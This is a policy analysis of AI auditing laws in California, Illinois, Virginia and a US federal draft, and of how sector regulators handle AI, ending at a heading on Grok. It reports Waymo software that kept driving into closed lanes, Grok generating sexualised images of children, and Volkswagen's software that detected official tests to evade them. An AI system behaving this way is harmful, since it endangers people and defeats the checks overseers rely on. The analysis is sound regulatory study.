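California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the IVO designation, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Both will be run by the Government Operations Agency, which also contains the state's technology department. Senator Jerry McNerney was the author of SB 813. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes it.

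Under SB 813, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they should lose the title. It must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems in operation, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

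Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report covers the IVO itself, so the IVO need not disclose in it its findings about any company.

The register applies to a wider group. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. To register, auditors describe their services, procedures and certifications, and list the California laws under which they do audits. They do not have to pass any test of skill. They also have to follow several rules on independence:

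- An auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest.
- An auditor cannot assess its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- An auditor cannot assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months.
- The people doing an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.

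An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, they can discuss a job with the client the day after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of these rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

The auditor gives its report to the company. The report has to explain the results, suggest fixes where appropriate and describe any gaps in the evidence. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency, so a company could keep a bad report to itself, as some employers did in New York.

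Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. But AB 1405 provides for investigations only after a complaint, and few outsiders will know enough to complain about a report they cannot read. The auditor's employees are better placed to spot misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it.

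### What lawmakers removed from SB 813

SB 813 began much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. According to the legislature's summaries of earlier versions, private bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. The attorney general would have designated these bodies for three years at a time.

Certification would also have helped developers in court. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. The person suing could still have won, but would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption.

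The presumption would have given companies a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme. It would also have made a certificate from a lenient body valuable, to the detriment of people harmed by the product. The final law keeps only a small part of this benefit for companies. A court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

Lawmakers then planned a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. It would have written two sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One would have covered compliance with California law, and the other would have been used to recognise systems substantially safer than the law required.

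Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, welcomed the change the next day. The amendments also made clear that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. California now has a way to approve verifiers, but it has dropped the plan for a public body to decide what counts as good AI, which is the government's main job in Hadfield and Clark's model.

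### Would a university study count as an audit?

Under AB 1405, a university team that studies a hiring tool on its own initiative probably does not have to register, though the wording leaves some doubt. A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for an AI product to comply with state law. Researchers who send in matched résumés are testing the tool's scores, not the vendor's controls, so their work should fall outside this definition.

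Some studies come close to being a covered audit under AB 1405. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and carry out a safety framework. If a university team investigates whether a developer's safeguards match its framework, the team could be assessing systems that the developer needs for compliance. AB 1405 bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, whether or not they sell it, and has no exemption for research or unpaid work.

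AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". A research team that chose its own question has no client, so it might not be able to register, and it would be odd for the law to require registration from people who cannot register. The law also sets penalties only for registered auditors. The more sensible reading is therefore that independent researchers do not have to register. If a hospital asked the same team to check the hospital's compliance with state law, the team would probably have to register, even if it worked for free.

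According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version covered only audits that a state law requires, which would have avoided most of this problem. The agency can still make regulations under the final law, and a short rule exempting independent research would settle the matter before 2029. Without one, a cautious university lawyer might tell researchers to drop a lawful project.

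### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits of the largest frontier AI developers. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, every frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must have a yearly audit. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

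The developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework. Because the developer writes its own framework, it could pass the audit by making fairly modest promises and keeping them. For example, an auditor might confirm that a developer had tested its models once a year, as promised, without judging whether that was often enough.

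Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.03% of it to a $3 million penalty, and might worry more about the damage to its reputation from a published failure.

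### Virginia's study

Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026) describes a bill under which Virginia's technology agency would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether AI followed best practices for preventing injuries and property damage. The legislature instead told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the idea, and the governor approved the study in April.

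The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) asks the commission to examine what risks AI poses in the state, whether anyone can measure them, which standards and methods already exist, and what a scheme would cost. If the commission favours IVOs, it must also consider whether the state could license them and which agency could run the scheme.

The report was due by 1 November 2026, but the commission does not appear to have published it. In October, state delegate Cliff Hayes predicted that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026). A different legislative commission had just recommended regulation. It is still unclear whether the regulation will include IVOs.

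### The Great American AI Act

The federal draft comes closest to a full system of licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Like the Illinois law, it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The US government's AI testing centre, which the draft calls CAISI, would license the IVOs. It could revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously failed to stay independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO to verify its compliance twice a year. Roll Call reports that the centre would receive the results. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and federal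 and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop them.

The IVO would also assess whether the developer's framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It could conclude that the laboratory in the earlier example, which tests its models once a year, had kept its promise but that the promise was inadequate. This assessment is much more useful than checking compliance alone, but requires far more judgement.

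A commission of House Democrats thought the draft fell short of what was needed, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would restrict state AI laws for three years, which might stop the Illinois audits. The Republican representative Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists the proposal as "under deliberation" and records no progress since its release. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

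### How the schemes compare

| | Regulatory markets | California | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a check? | Every company in a regulated field | Nobody | Large frontier developers, yearly | Large frontier developers, twice a year |
| Who sets the standards? | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | The agency sets criteria for IVOs; auditors use recognised industry standards | The law sets requirements for safety frameworks; each developer writes its own | The law sets requirements; the commerce secretary can add minimum standards |
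| Who picks and pays the verifier? | The company, from a licensed list | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The company, from a licensed list |
| Who sees the results? | The government measures outcomes directly | The company | The public, through a published report | The federal AI centre |
| Who can punish a bad verifier? | The licensing government | The agency, which can also refer cases to the attorney general | The attorney general enforces the law as a whole | The federal AI centre, by revoking its licence |
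| Who can punish the company? | The private regulator, with the government's permission | SB 813 and AB 1405 give nobody this power | The attorney general | Federal and state authorities |

None of these schemes would assign verifiers to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Even Hadfield and Clark want companies to choose their own verifiers, because they think competition will produce cheaper and better methods.

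### Are there enough qualified verifiers?

According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet. BSA complains that California could designate organisations with little experience, because SB 813 does not require a minimum track record, accreditation by a recognised body or independent validation of an applicant's methods.

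Hadfield and Clark would reply that companies and investors will not build these skills until they can expect customers. Illinois gives auditors almost 18 months to prepare, and its $500 million threshold should limit demand to a few developers. A small number of competent teams might be enough for basic audits. California can also refuse to designate weak applicants, because SB 813 sets no minimum number of IVOs.

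The shortage is a more serious problem for the register. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills, but the agency does not test for them before registration. Registered auditors must also display their registration number in advertisements for their audits. The agency will state online that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number may assume that it is.

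### Can verifiers work without settled standards?

BSA also thinks California is moving too early. Audit methods vary with the product and its risks, and an official designation might favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best. BSA would rather build on international standards, including the more than 20 AI standards that an ISO committee has already published. It also points out that SB 813 does not specify how a standard becomes an "identified" one that courts can consider.

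The uncertainty about courts is a fair criticism, and the agency should say clearly which standards it has identified. But waiting for international agreement would leave many political choices to industry committees. Before experts agree on how to prevent discrimination or fraud, a government can decide how much of it to tolerate, and verifiers can then try different methods.

California has largely not taken that approach. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so it relies on the kind of private standards that Hadfield and Clark distrust. This matters more for catastrophic risks than for hiring tools, because employment law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. Under the federal draft, the IVOs would decide what counts as an "acceptable" risk if the government did not define it.

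BSA instead proposes that companies run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their own high-risk AI. This would probably help companies find problems, but outsiders would still have to trust the results.

### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

California's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes the most obvious pressure on auditors to be lenient, but they may still hope for next year's contract.

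Hadfield and Clark answer that a verifier has more to lose from losing its licence than from losing one client. That is convincing only if the government is likely to notice when a verifier is lenient. California's agency does not have to repeat any audits. The federal centre would be better placed to notice, because it would receive results from every large developer and could compare IVOs. But it would need experienced staff and some independence from politics, and its recent loss of leadership makes both doubtful.

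The draft would also shield IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This could help honest verifiers who fear lawsuits from unhappy clients, but it could also protect careless ones unless Congress limited the shield to honest mistakes.

### Can the riskiest companies stay out?

Under California's scheme, a company that expects to fail an audit can skip it. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible, which probably made it easier to pass but limits what it can achieve.

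Outside pressure could still lead some companies to take part. Hospitals and employers could refuse to buy AI that no IVO has assessed, and insurers could charge more to cover it. BSA worries that companies will feel forced to commission audits to defend themselves in court. It wants the law to say that the absence of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. If BSA is right about the pressure, the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. But a company that expects a damaging report may still prefer the risks of not having one.

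Compulsory audits solve this only for the companies a law covers. Neither the Illinois audits nor the federal ones would cover a laboratory with a dangerous model but less than $500 million in revenue, or the vendor of a hiring tool, however many applicants the tool scored. California's IVOs could assess the hiring tool, but only if the vendor or one of its customers asked them to.

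## How would an AI agency fit beside lawmakers and sector agencies?

The new audit laws leave out most everyday AI systems, but many of those systems already have a regulator. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease, road-safety agencies regulate driverless cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination in hiring.

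Sector agencies know things about their fields that an AI agency would have to learn. The FDA knows that nurses who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, so a tool can do harm even when most of its errors are false alarms. It has decades of experience deciding how many errors are acceptable for a given benefit. It also knows whether to pursue the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor when something goes wrong. An AI agency would be better at working out why a model made a mistake and whether a software update is likely to fix it.

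### AI medical devices after approval

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Most went through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that a new device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new scanner, provided the error rate stays within the plan's limits.

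Once a medical device is in use, people outside the FDA hold most of the evidence. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer normally decides whether to recall a device. The FDA then rates the danger and monitors the recall, and it can order one if a dangerous device stays in use.

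*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The system catches faults, but many of them only after doctors have started using the device.

Injury reports are much less useful for finding out whether the AI caused an injury. In 2021 Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. The FDA had not confirmed these reports, and they don't include the number of operations surgeons performed with TruDi. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said there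 was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injuries. To settle the question, someone would have to compare surgical records with the device's logs, which hospitals and the manufacturer hold.

Some medical AI never goes through the FDA. Without FDA authorisation, the patient-record software company Epic supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, they measured 0.63. The tool raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only about one alert in eight was right, and it missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

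The Michigan team could do this because its hospital held the tool's scores and the patients' records, and its doctors could define when sepsis had begun. An AI agency without patient records could not have repeated the study, even with excellent engineers. Epic later released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, deals with defects in Waymo's vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive in the state.

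According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and submitted, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. An internal safety committee stopped freeway driving the next day, and in June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo owned all 3,871 cars, held the data, assessed it and carried out the remedy.

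The remedy did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the update made such incidents rarer without knowing the number of freeway miles.

This time other people saw some of the trouble. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering zones with workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents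 had caused no collisions or injuries.

The DMV could make this decision without understanding Waymo's neural networks because it knew that a car entering a closed lane could kill a road worker, and it was unwilling to wait for that to happen. Waymo points to an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles and is weak evidence of safety in construction zones. The order was also narrow, allowing Waymo to keep driving on city streets. The DMV could do this because the state's new rules let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains.

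According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards to get the ban lifted. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that companies applying for a driverless permit must describe their safety case but need not submit all the evidence behind it. The DMV also dropped a plan to require an updated description within ten business days of any major change, because companies said the wording was unclear and the work burdensome. It can ask for more information and hire outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. An AI agency could supply such experts to help judge the evidence.

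NHTSA faces the same difficulty with school buses. In November 2025 it questioned Waymo after the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo updated its software. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after it (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

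| | AI medical devices | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the data? | Manufacturers and hospitals | Waymo; police and bystanders saw some incidents |
| Who judged it? | Usually the manufacturer first, then the FDA; researchers with hospital records | Waymo's safety committees, then the DMV |
| Who acted? | Usually the manufacturer; the FDA can order a recall | Waymo in the spring; the DMV in November, after which Waymo also left freeways in other states |

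A regulator that depends on a company's data also has to be able to punish the company for lying. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding part of the video of the incident, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

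### Central regulator, sector agencies or both

Governments could give all this work to one AI regulator, leave it to sector agencies, or let sector agencies keep their powers and get help from a central technical body.

| | One central AI regulator | Sector agencies alone | Sector agencies with a central technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests a general-purpose model? | The AI regulator | Nobody has a clear duty to | The central body |
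| Who judges a product? | The AI regulator | The sector agency | The sector agency, with technical help |
| Main strength | Scarce specialists work in one place | Decisions come from people who know the field | Each side does what it knows best |
| Main weakness | It knows little about each field | Small agencies lack specialists, and some products have no regulator | Slow handovers and disputes over who is in charge |

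The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the central, seven-member standards commission that lawmakers later cut from SB 813. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber argued that no seven people could have expertise in medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and everything else. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards for each field. Either would have helped, but the commission would then have depended on people who already understood those fields.

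The UK has mostly relied on existing regulators. In 2023 its government asked them to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. It created no new legal duties. The Information Commissioner's Office has audited recruitment tools, which shows that relying on existing regulators can work when they have both the power and the interest.

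A hiring tool in the UK has no regulator of its own. The Information Commissioner's Office covers applicants' data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the tool picks good candidates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) lists recruitment and employment among the areas where regulation is patchy. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, which a parliamentary committee called "clearly insufficient".

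A shared technical body would get more expertise from such money. If ten agencies each hire four AI specialists, that takes 40 people, and each team will probably lack someone who understands a subject such as speech recognition. A shared team of 20 could cover more subjects and send the right person to each case. The UK's AI Security Institute has such specialists but concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is less useful to regulators of hiring or lending.

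### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining a specialised AI agency with sector agencies. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each country's market surveillance authorities, which can investigate products and take unsafe ones off sale, supervise most high-risk AI systems. These authorities are often existing regulators. For example, the medical device authority handles AI in medical devices, and financial supervisors handle AI that banks use to judge who gets credit.

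Private organisations called notified bodies must also check some products before they go on sale. A national authority approves and monitors these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that checks its product, so they face much the same temptation as other hired auditors. Most medical software already needs a notified body's approval, and the same body is meant to check the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product, though the Act classes hiring as high-risk.

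Job applicants have one extra protection. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for a high-risk system's documents. If the documents do not show whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test. This combines the equality body's expertise in discrimination with the authority's power to access the product.

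Little of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Older laws on discrimination, data protection and medical devices still apply.

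The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a larger role. The office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This should spare such companies from dealing with up to 27 national authorities, but one office in Brussels will judge products in fields where it has little experience.

### When one model sits under many products

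Suppose a laboratory's language model runs a hiring tool, a program that writes up doctors' notes and a bank's customer chatbot. None of their three regulators has a strong reason to test the model for dangerous abilities, and it would be wasteful for all of them to do so. The work could run like this:

1. The AI agency tests the model. Its report names the exact version, the conditions of the test and any weaknesses it found.
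2. The laboratory passes on what its customers need to know, such as a tendency to invent facts in long documents.
3. Each vendor tests its own product with its own instructions and data. The sector agency, or an auditor it trusts, checks the result.
4. If a sector agency finds a fault that seems to come from the model, it tells the AI agency, which warns the regulators of other products that use it.
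5. When the laboratory changes the model, it tells the vendors in time for them to repeat their tests.

Only the fourth step is hard for sector agencies to do alone. If the note-writing program starts leaving out negatives, so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain", the FDA or a hospital might notice. The same fault could turn "no criminal record" into "criminal record" in the hiring tool, but the hiring regulator would have no reason to hear about a problem with medical notes.

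EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information the office considers relevant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the draft Great American AI Act would similarly let the federal AI centre refer problems found by auditors to the agencies responsible for the field concerned.

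A good test result for the model must not count as approval of the product, because the vendor's instructions also affect the product's decisions. Some results should be shared only in summary. A hospital regulator may need to know that a model has failed a biological weapons test, but not the instructions the model produced.

### Duplicate audits, gaps and conflicting orders

Companies complain most about duplicate audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes. It warned that companies could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". California was also considering separate audits for companion chatbots at the time.

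The July version of SB 813 sensibly addressed part of this problem by telling the commission to accept a report written for a similar requirement elsewhere, provided it also met California's own rules. Agencies can go further by sharing evidence while making their own judgements. For example, a privacy regulator and a discrimination regulator could use the same logs from a hiring tool to look for different faults. But agencies that all rely on one auditor will share that auditor's mistakes, so one of them should repeat some of the auditor's work.

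Gaps in oversight are harder to see because nobody complains about an audit that never happens. Epic's sepsis tool fell into one gap, and the hiring tool's accuracy falls into another. Lawmakers could require the central body to keep a list of important AI uses and the agency in charge of each. If a use had no agency in charge, lawmakers would have to assign one or openly accept the risk.

Agencies can also give a company conflicting orders. A privacy regulator may tell a hiring vendor to delete data about applicants' ethnicity, while a discrimination regulator wants the same data to compare pass rates. If an AI agency told a laboratory to block detailed answers about poisons, an approved tool for emergency doctors might stop working. The agencies should have to consult each other before giving such orders, except in an emergency. The stricter safety order could then apply for a few days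 while they settle the dispute, unless following it would put people in more danger, as it might in a hospital.

### What only lawmakers can do

An agency can measure a risk, but in a democracy lawmakers should decide how much of it people have to accept. If driverless cars cause far fewer injuries overall but put road workers in new danger, engineers can estimate both effects. Whether the drop in injuries makes up for the new danger is a political question. Lawmakers can answer it with a general standard instead of a figure for every product. For instance, they can require driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful human drivers, and say whether that applies on each kind of road or only on average.

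Lawmakers also have to define an AI agency's powers clearly. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what such a law means. An AI agency with a vague mandate could spend years in court. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related concern about SB 813, which did not say whether the commission's standards would go through the usual public consultation or whether courts could review them.

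The agency's funding matters as much as its powers. Lawmakers can pay for the agency from taxes or charge the industry, and a budget fixed for several years would make it harder to punish the agency for an unwelcome finding. Only lawmakers can give researchers lasting protection, because a company can withdraw its safe harbour promise and an agency cannot rewrite the laws on computer crime and copyright.

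Someone also has to check the agency. Encode, a campaign group, asked that the legislature appoint some members of California's proposed commission so that the governor would not control it. The bill's author agreed to two such appointments. Lawmakers can also demand yearly reports, have public auditors examine the agency's work, and set an end date for its powers so that lawmakers have to decide whether to renew them.

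Few lawmakers can judge technical claims about AI without help. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it. Members now rely on the Congressional Research Service, a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, hearings and their own staff. State legislatures usually have less help. California's committee staff write careful analyses of bills, but much of their material comes from letters by companies, trade groups and campaigners, who all have a stake in the outcome. Technical advisers who work for the legislature itself could tell members which of those claims are true.

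### Federal and state authority in the US

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. How much state law is overridden varies by field. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to sue the maker of a medical device that passed the FDA's strictest review, if the device met the FDA's requirements. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which include most AI devices, have much weaker protection from such lawsuits.

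For cars, the federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. A driverless car blurs this division because its software is both part of the vehicle and the driver. In Waymo's case the overlap was useful because California's DMV acted eight days before Waymo filed its new recalls with NHTSA, while the federal recalls covered all 4,488 cars nationwide. The DMV's order did not apply in Arizona, where Waymo voluntarily stopped driving on freeways.

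Companies would rather follow one national rule than 50 state ones, and President Trump has taken their side. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year limit on them.

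A single national standard would make sense for tests of general-purpose models, since a model that can help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous in Ohio and California. It would make much less sense for products, because states already license doctors, drivers and insurers and know local conditions. Overriding state law before a federal agency is ready to do the work would also leave nobody responsible for it.

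### Is existing law enough?

Many people think a new agency is unnecessary. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called for an agency to license the most capable models. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with existing regulators playing a central part. A month earlier, four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had said their existing powers covered automated systems.

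This view has some support from past cases that were handled without an algorithm agency. In the 1980s American Airlines ran a program that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and it listed the company's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. Congress investigated, and new rules eventually dealt with the bias, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The DMV also restricted Waymo within a week of the incidents on 5 and 6 November, which a new agency with no experience of road safety might not have managed.

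A new agency would also take years to build, and companies could use the wait as an excuse for doing nothing. The agency might take specialists away from the FDA and NHTSA, which need them now. Sector agencies might then leave difficult AI cases to the new agency, even when they knew more about the harm.

These are good arguments against having one regulator for everything. They are much less convincing for general-purpose models, because no sector agency has a clear duty to test these models before someone uses one to do harm. Existing law mostly takes effect after an injury, which is too late for a biological weapon. Sector agencies also struggle to judge technical fixes, as Waymo's closed-lane and school-bus incidents suggest.

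The best arrangement is therefore a fairly small central body with legal power over general-purpose models and a duty to help sector agencies, which would keep the final say over products. The central body would not make up for a sector agency that does not want to act. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage one group without intent to discriminate, which is how biased hiring tools usually cause harm. Even if a central body measured the gap in pass rates precisely, the employment commission could still decline to pursue it.

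## How does a finding reach someone who can act on it?

Researchers and auditors often find faults that they have no power to fix. Before a finding makes a product safer, it usually has to get through six steps:

1. **Report.** Whoever found the fault tells the company, a regulator or the public.
2. **Confirmation.** Someone else repeats the measurement or finds the cause.
3. **Decision.** Someone with power over the product decides what has to change.
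4. **Correction.** The company repairs the product or withdraws it.
5. **Re-test.** Someone checks that the repair worked.
6. **Publication.** The people affected learn what happened.

The six steps don't always happen in the same order, and a finding can stall at any of them. The finding behind the Volkswagen diesel scandal got through all six because university engineers and government regulators each did work the other could not.

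### How Volkswagen was caught

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. Regulators normally tested cars indoors, on rollers, with a fixed pattern of speeds. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them around California, and one of them to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test in the California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory.

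The engineers had found a large gap but could not explain it. They had only two Volkswagens, which might have had faulty parts, and they could not read the engine software or make the company answer questions. Their May 2014 report did not name the manufacturers.

CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over. Volkswagen blamed the results on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a recall of nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB tested the update in May 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. It also varied its laboratory tests to narrow down the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The two agencies then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models for sale. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the full pollution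 controls only during that test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The regulators had approved these cars for years because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass the test they relied on. They needed someone to measure the cars differently. The university could do that, but a company that had misled regulators for more than a year could have ignored a university. Volkswagen confessed when it stood to lose the right to sell new cars.

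The re-test mattered as much as the discovery. If CARB had assumed the recall worked, the case might have ended with the cars still polluting. Because AI companies update their products so frequently, they will often tell a regulator that a fault has already been fixed.

### What outsiders measured on Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how users needed only a picture and a few words to generate images of children undressed and in sexualised positions. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X, so outsiders could count them.

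The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It judged that 101 of them sexualised children. At that rate, about 23,000 of the 4.6 million images would sexualise children. The group estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in total, mostly of adults.

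Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but this figure is an estimate. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the group that made the estimate also had to guess ages from appearance. Even 19,000 images would justify urgent action, so a regulator did not need a more precise count before stepping in.

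The sample could not show what people made privately in Grok's own app, or whether X had considered the danger before adding the feature. Only X's internal records could show whether it had.

### What regulators did about Grok, and when

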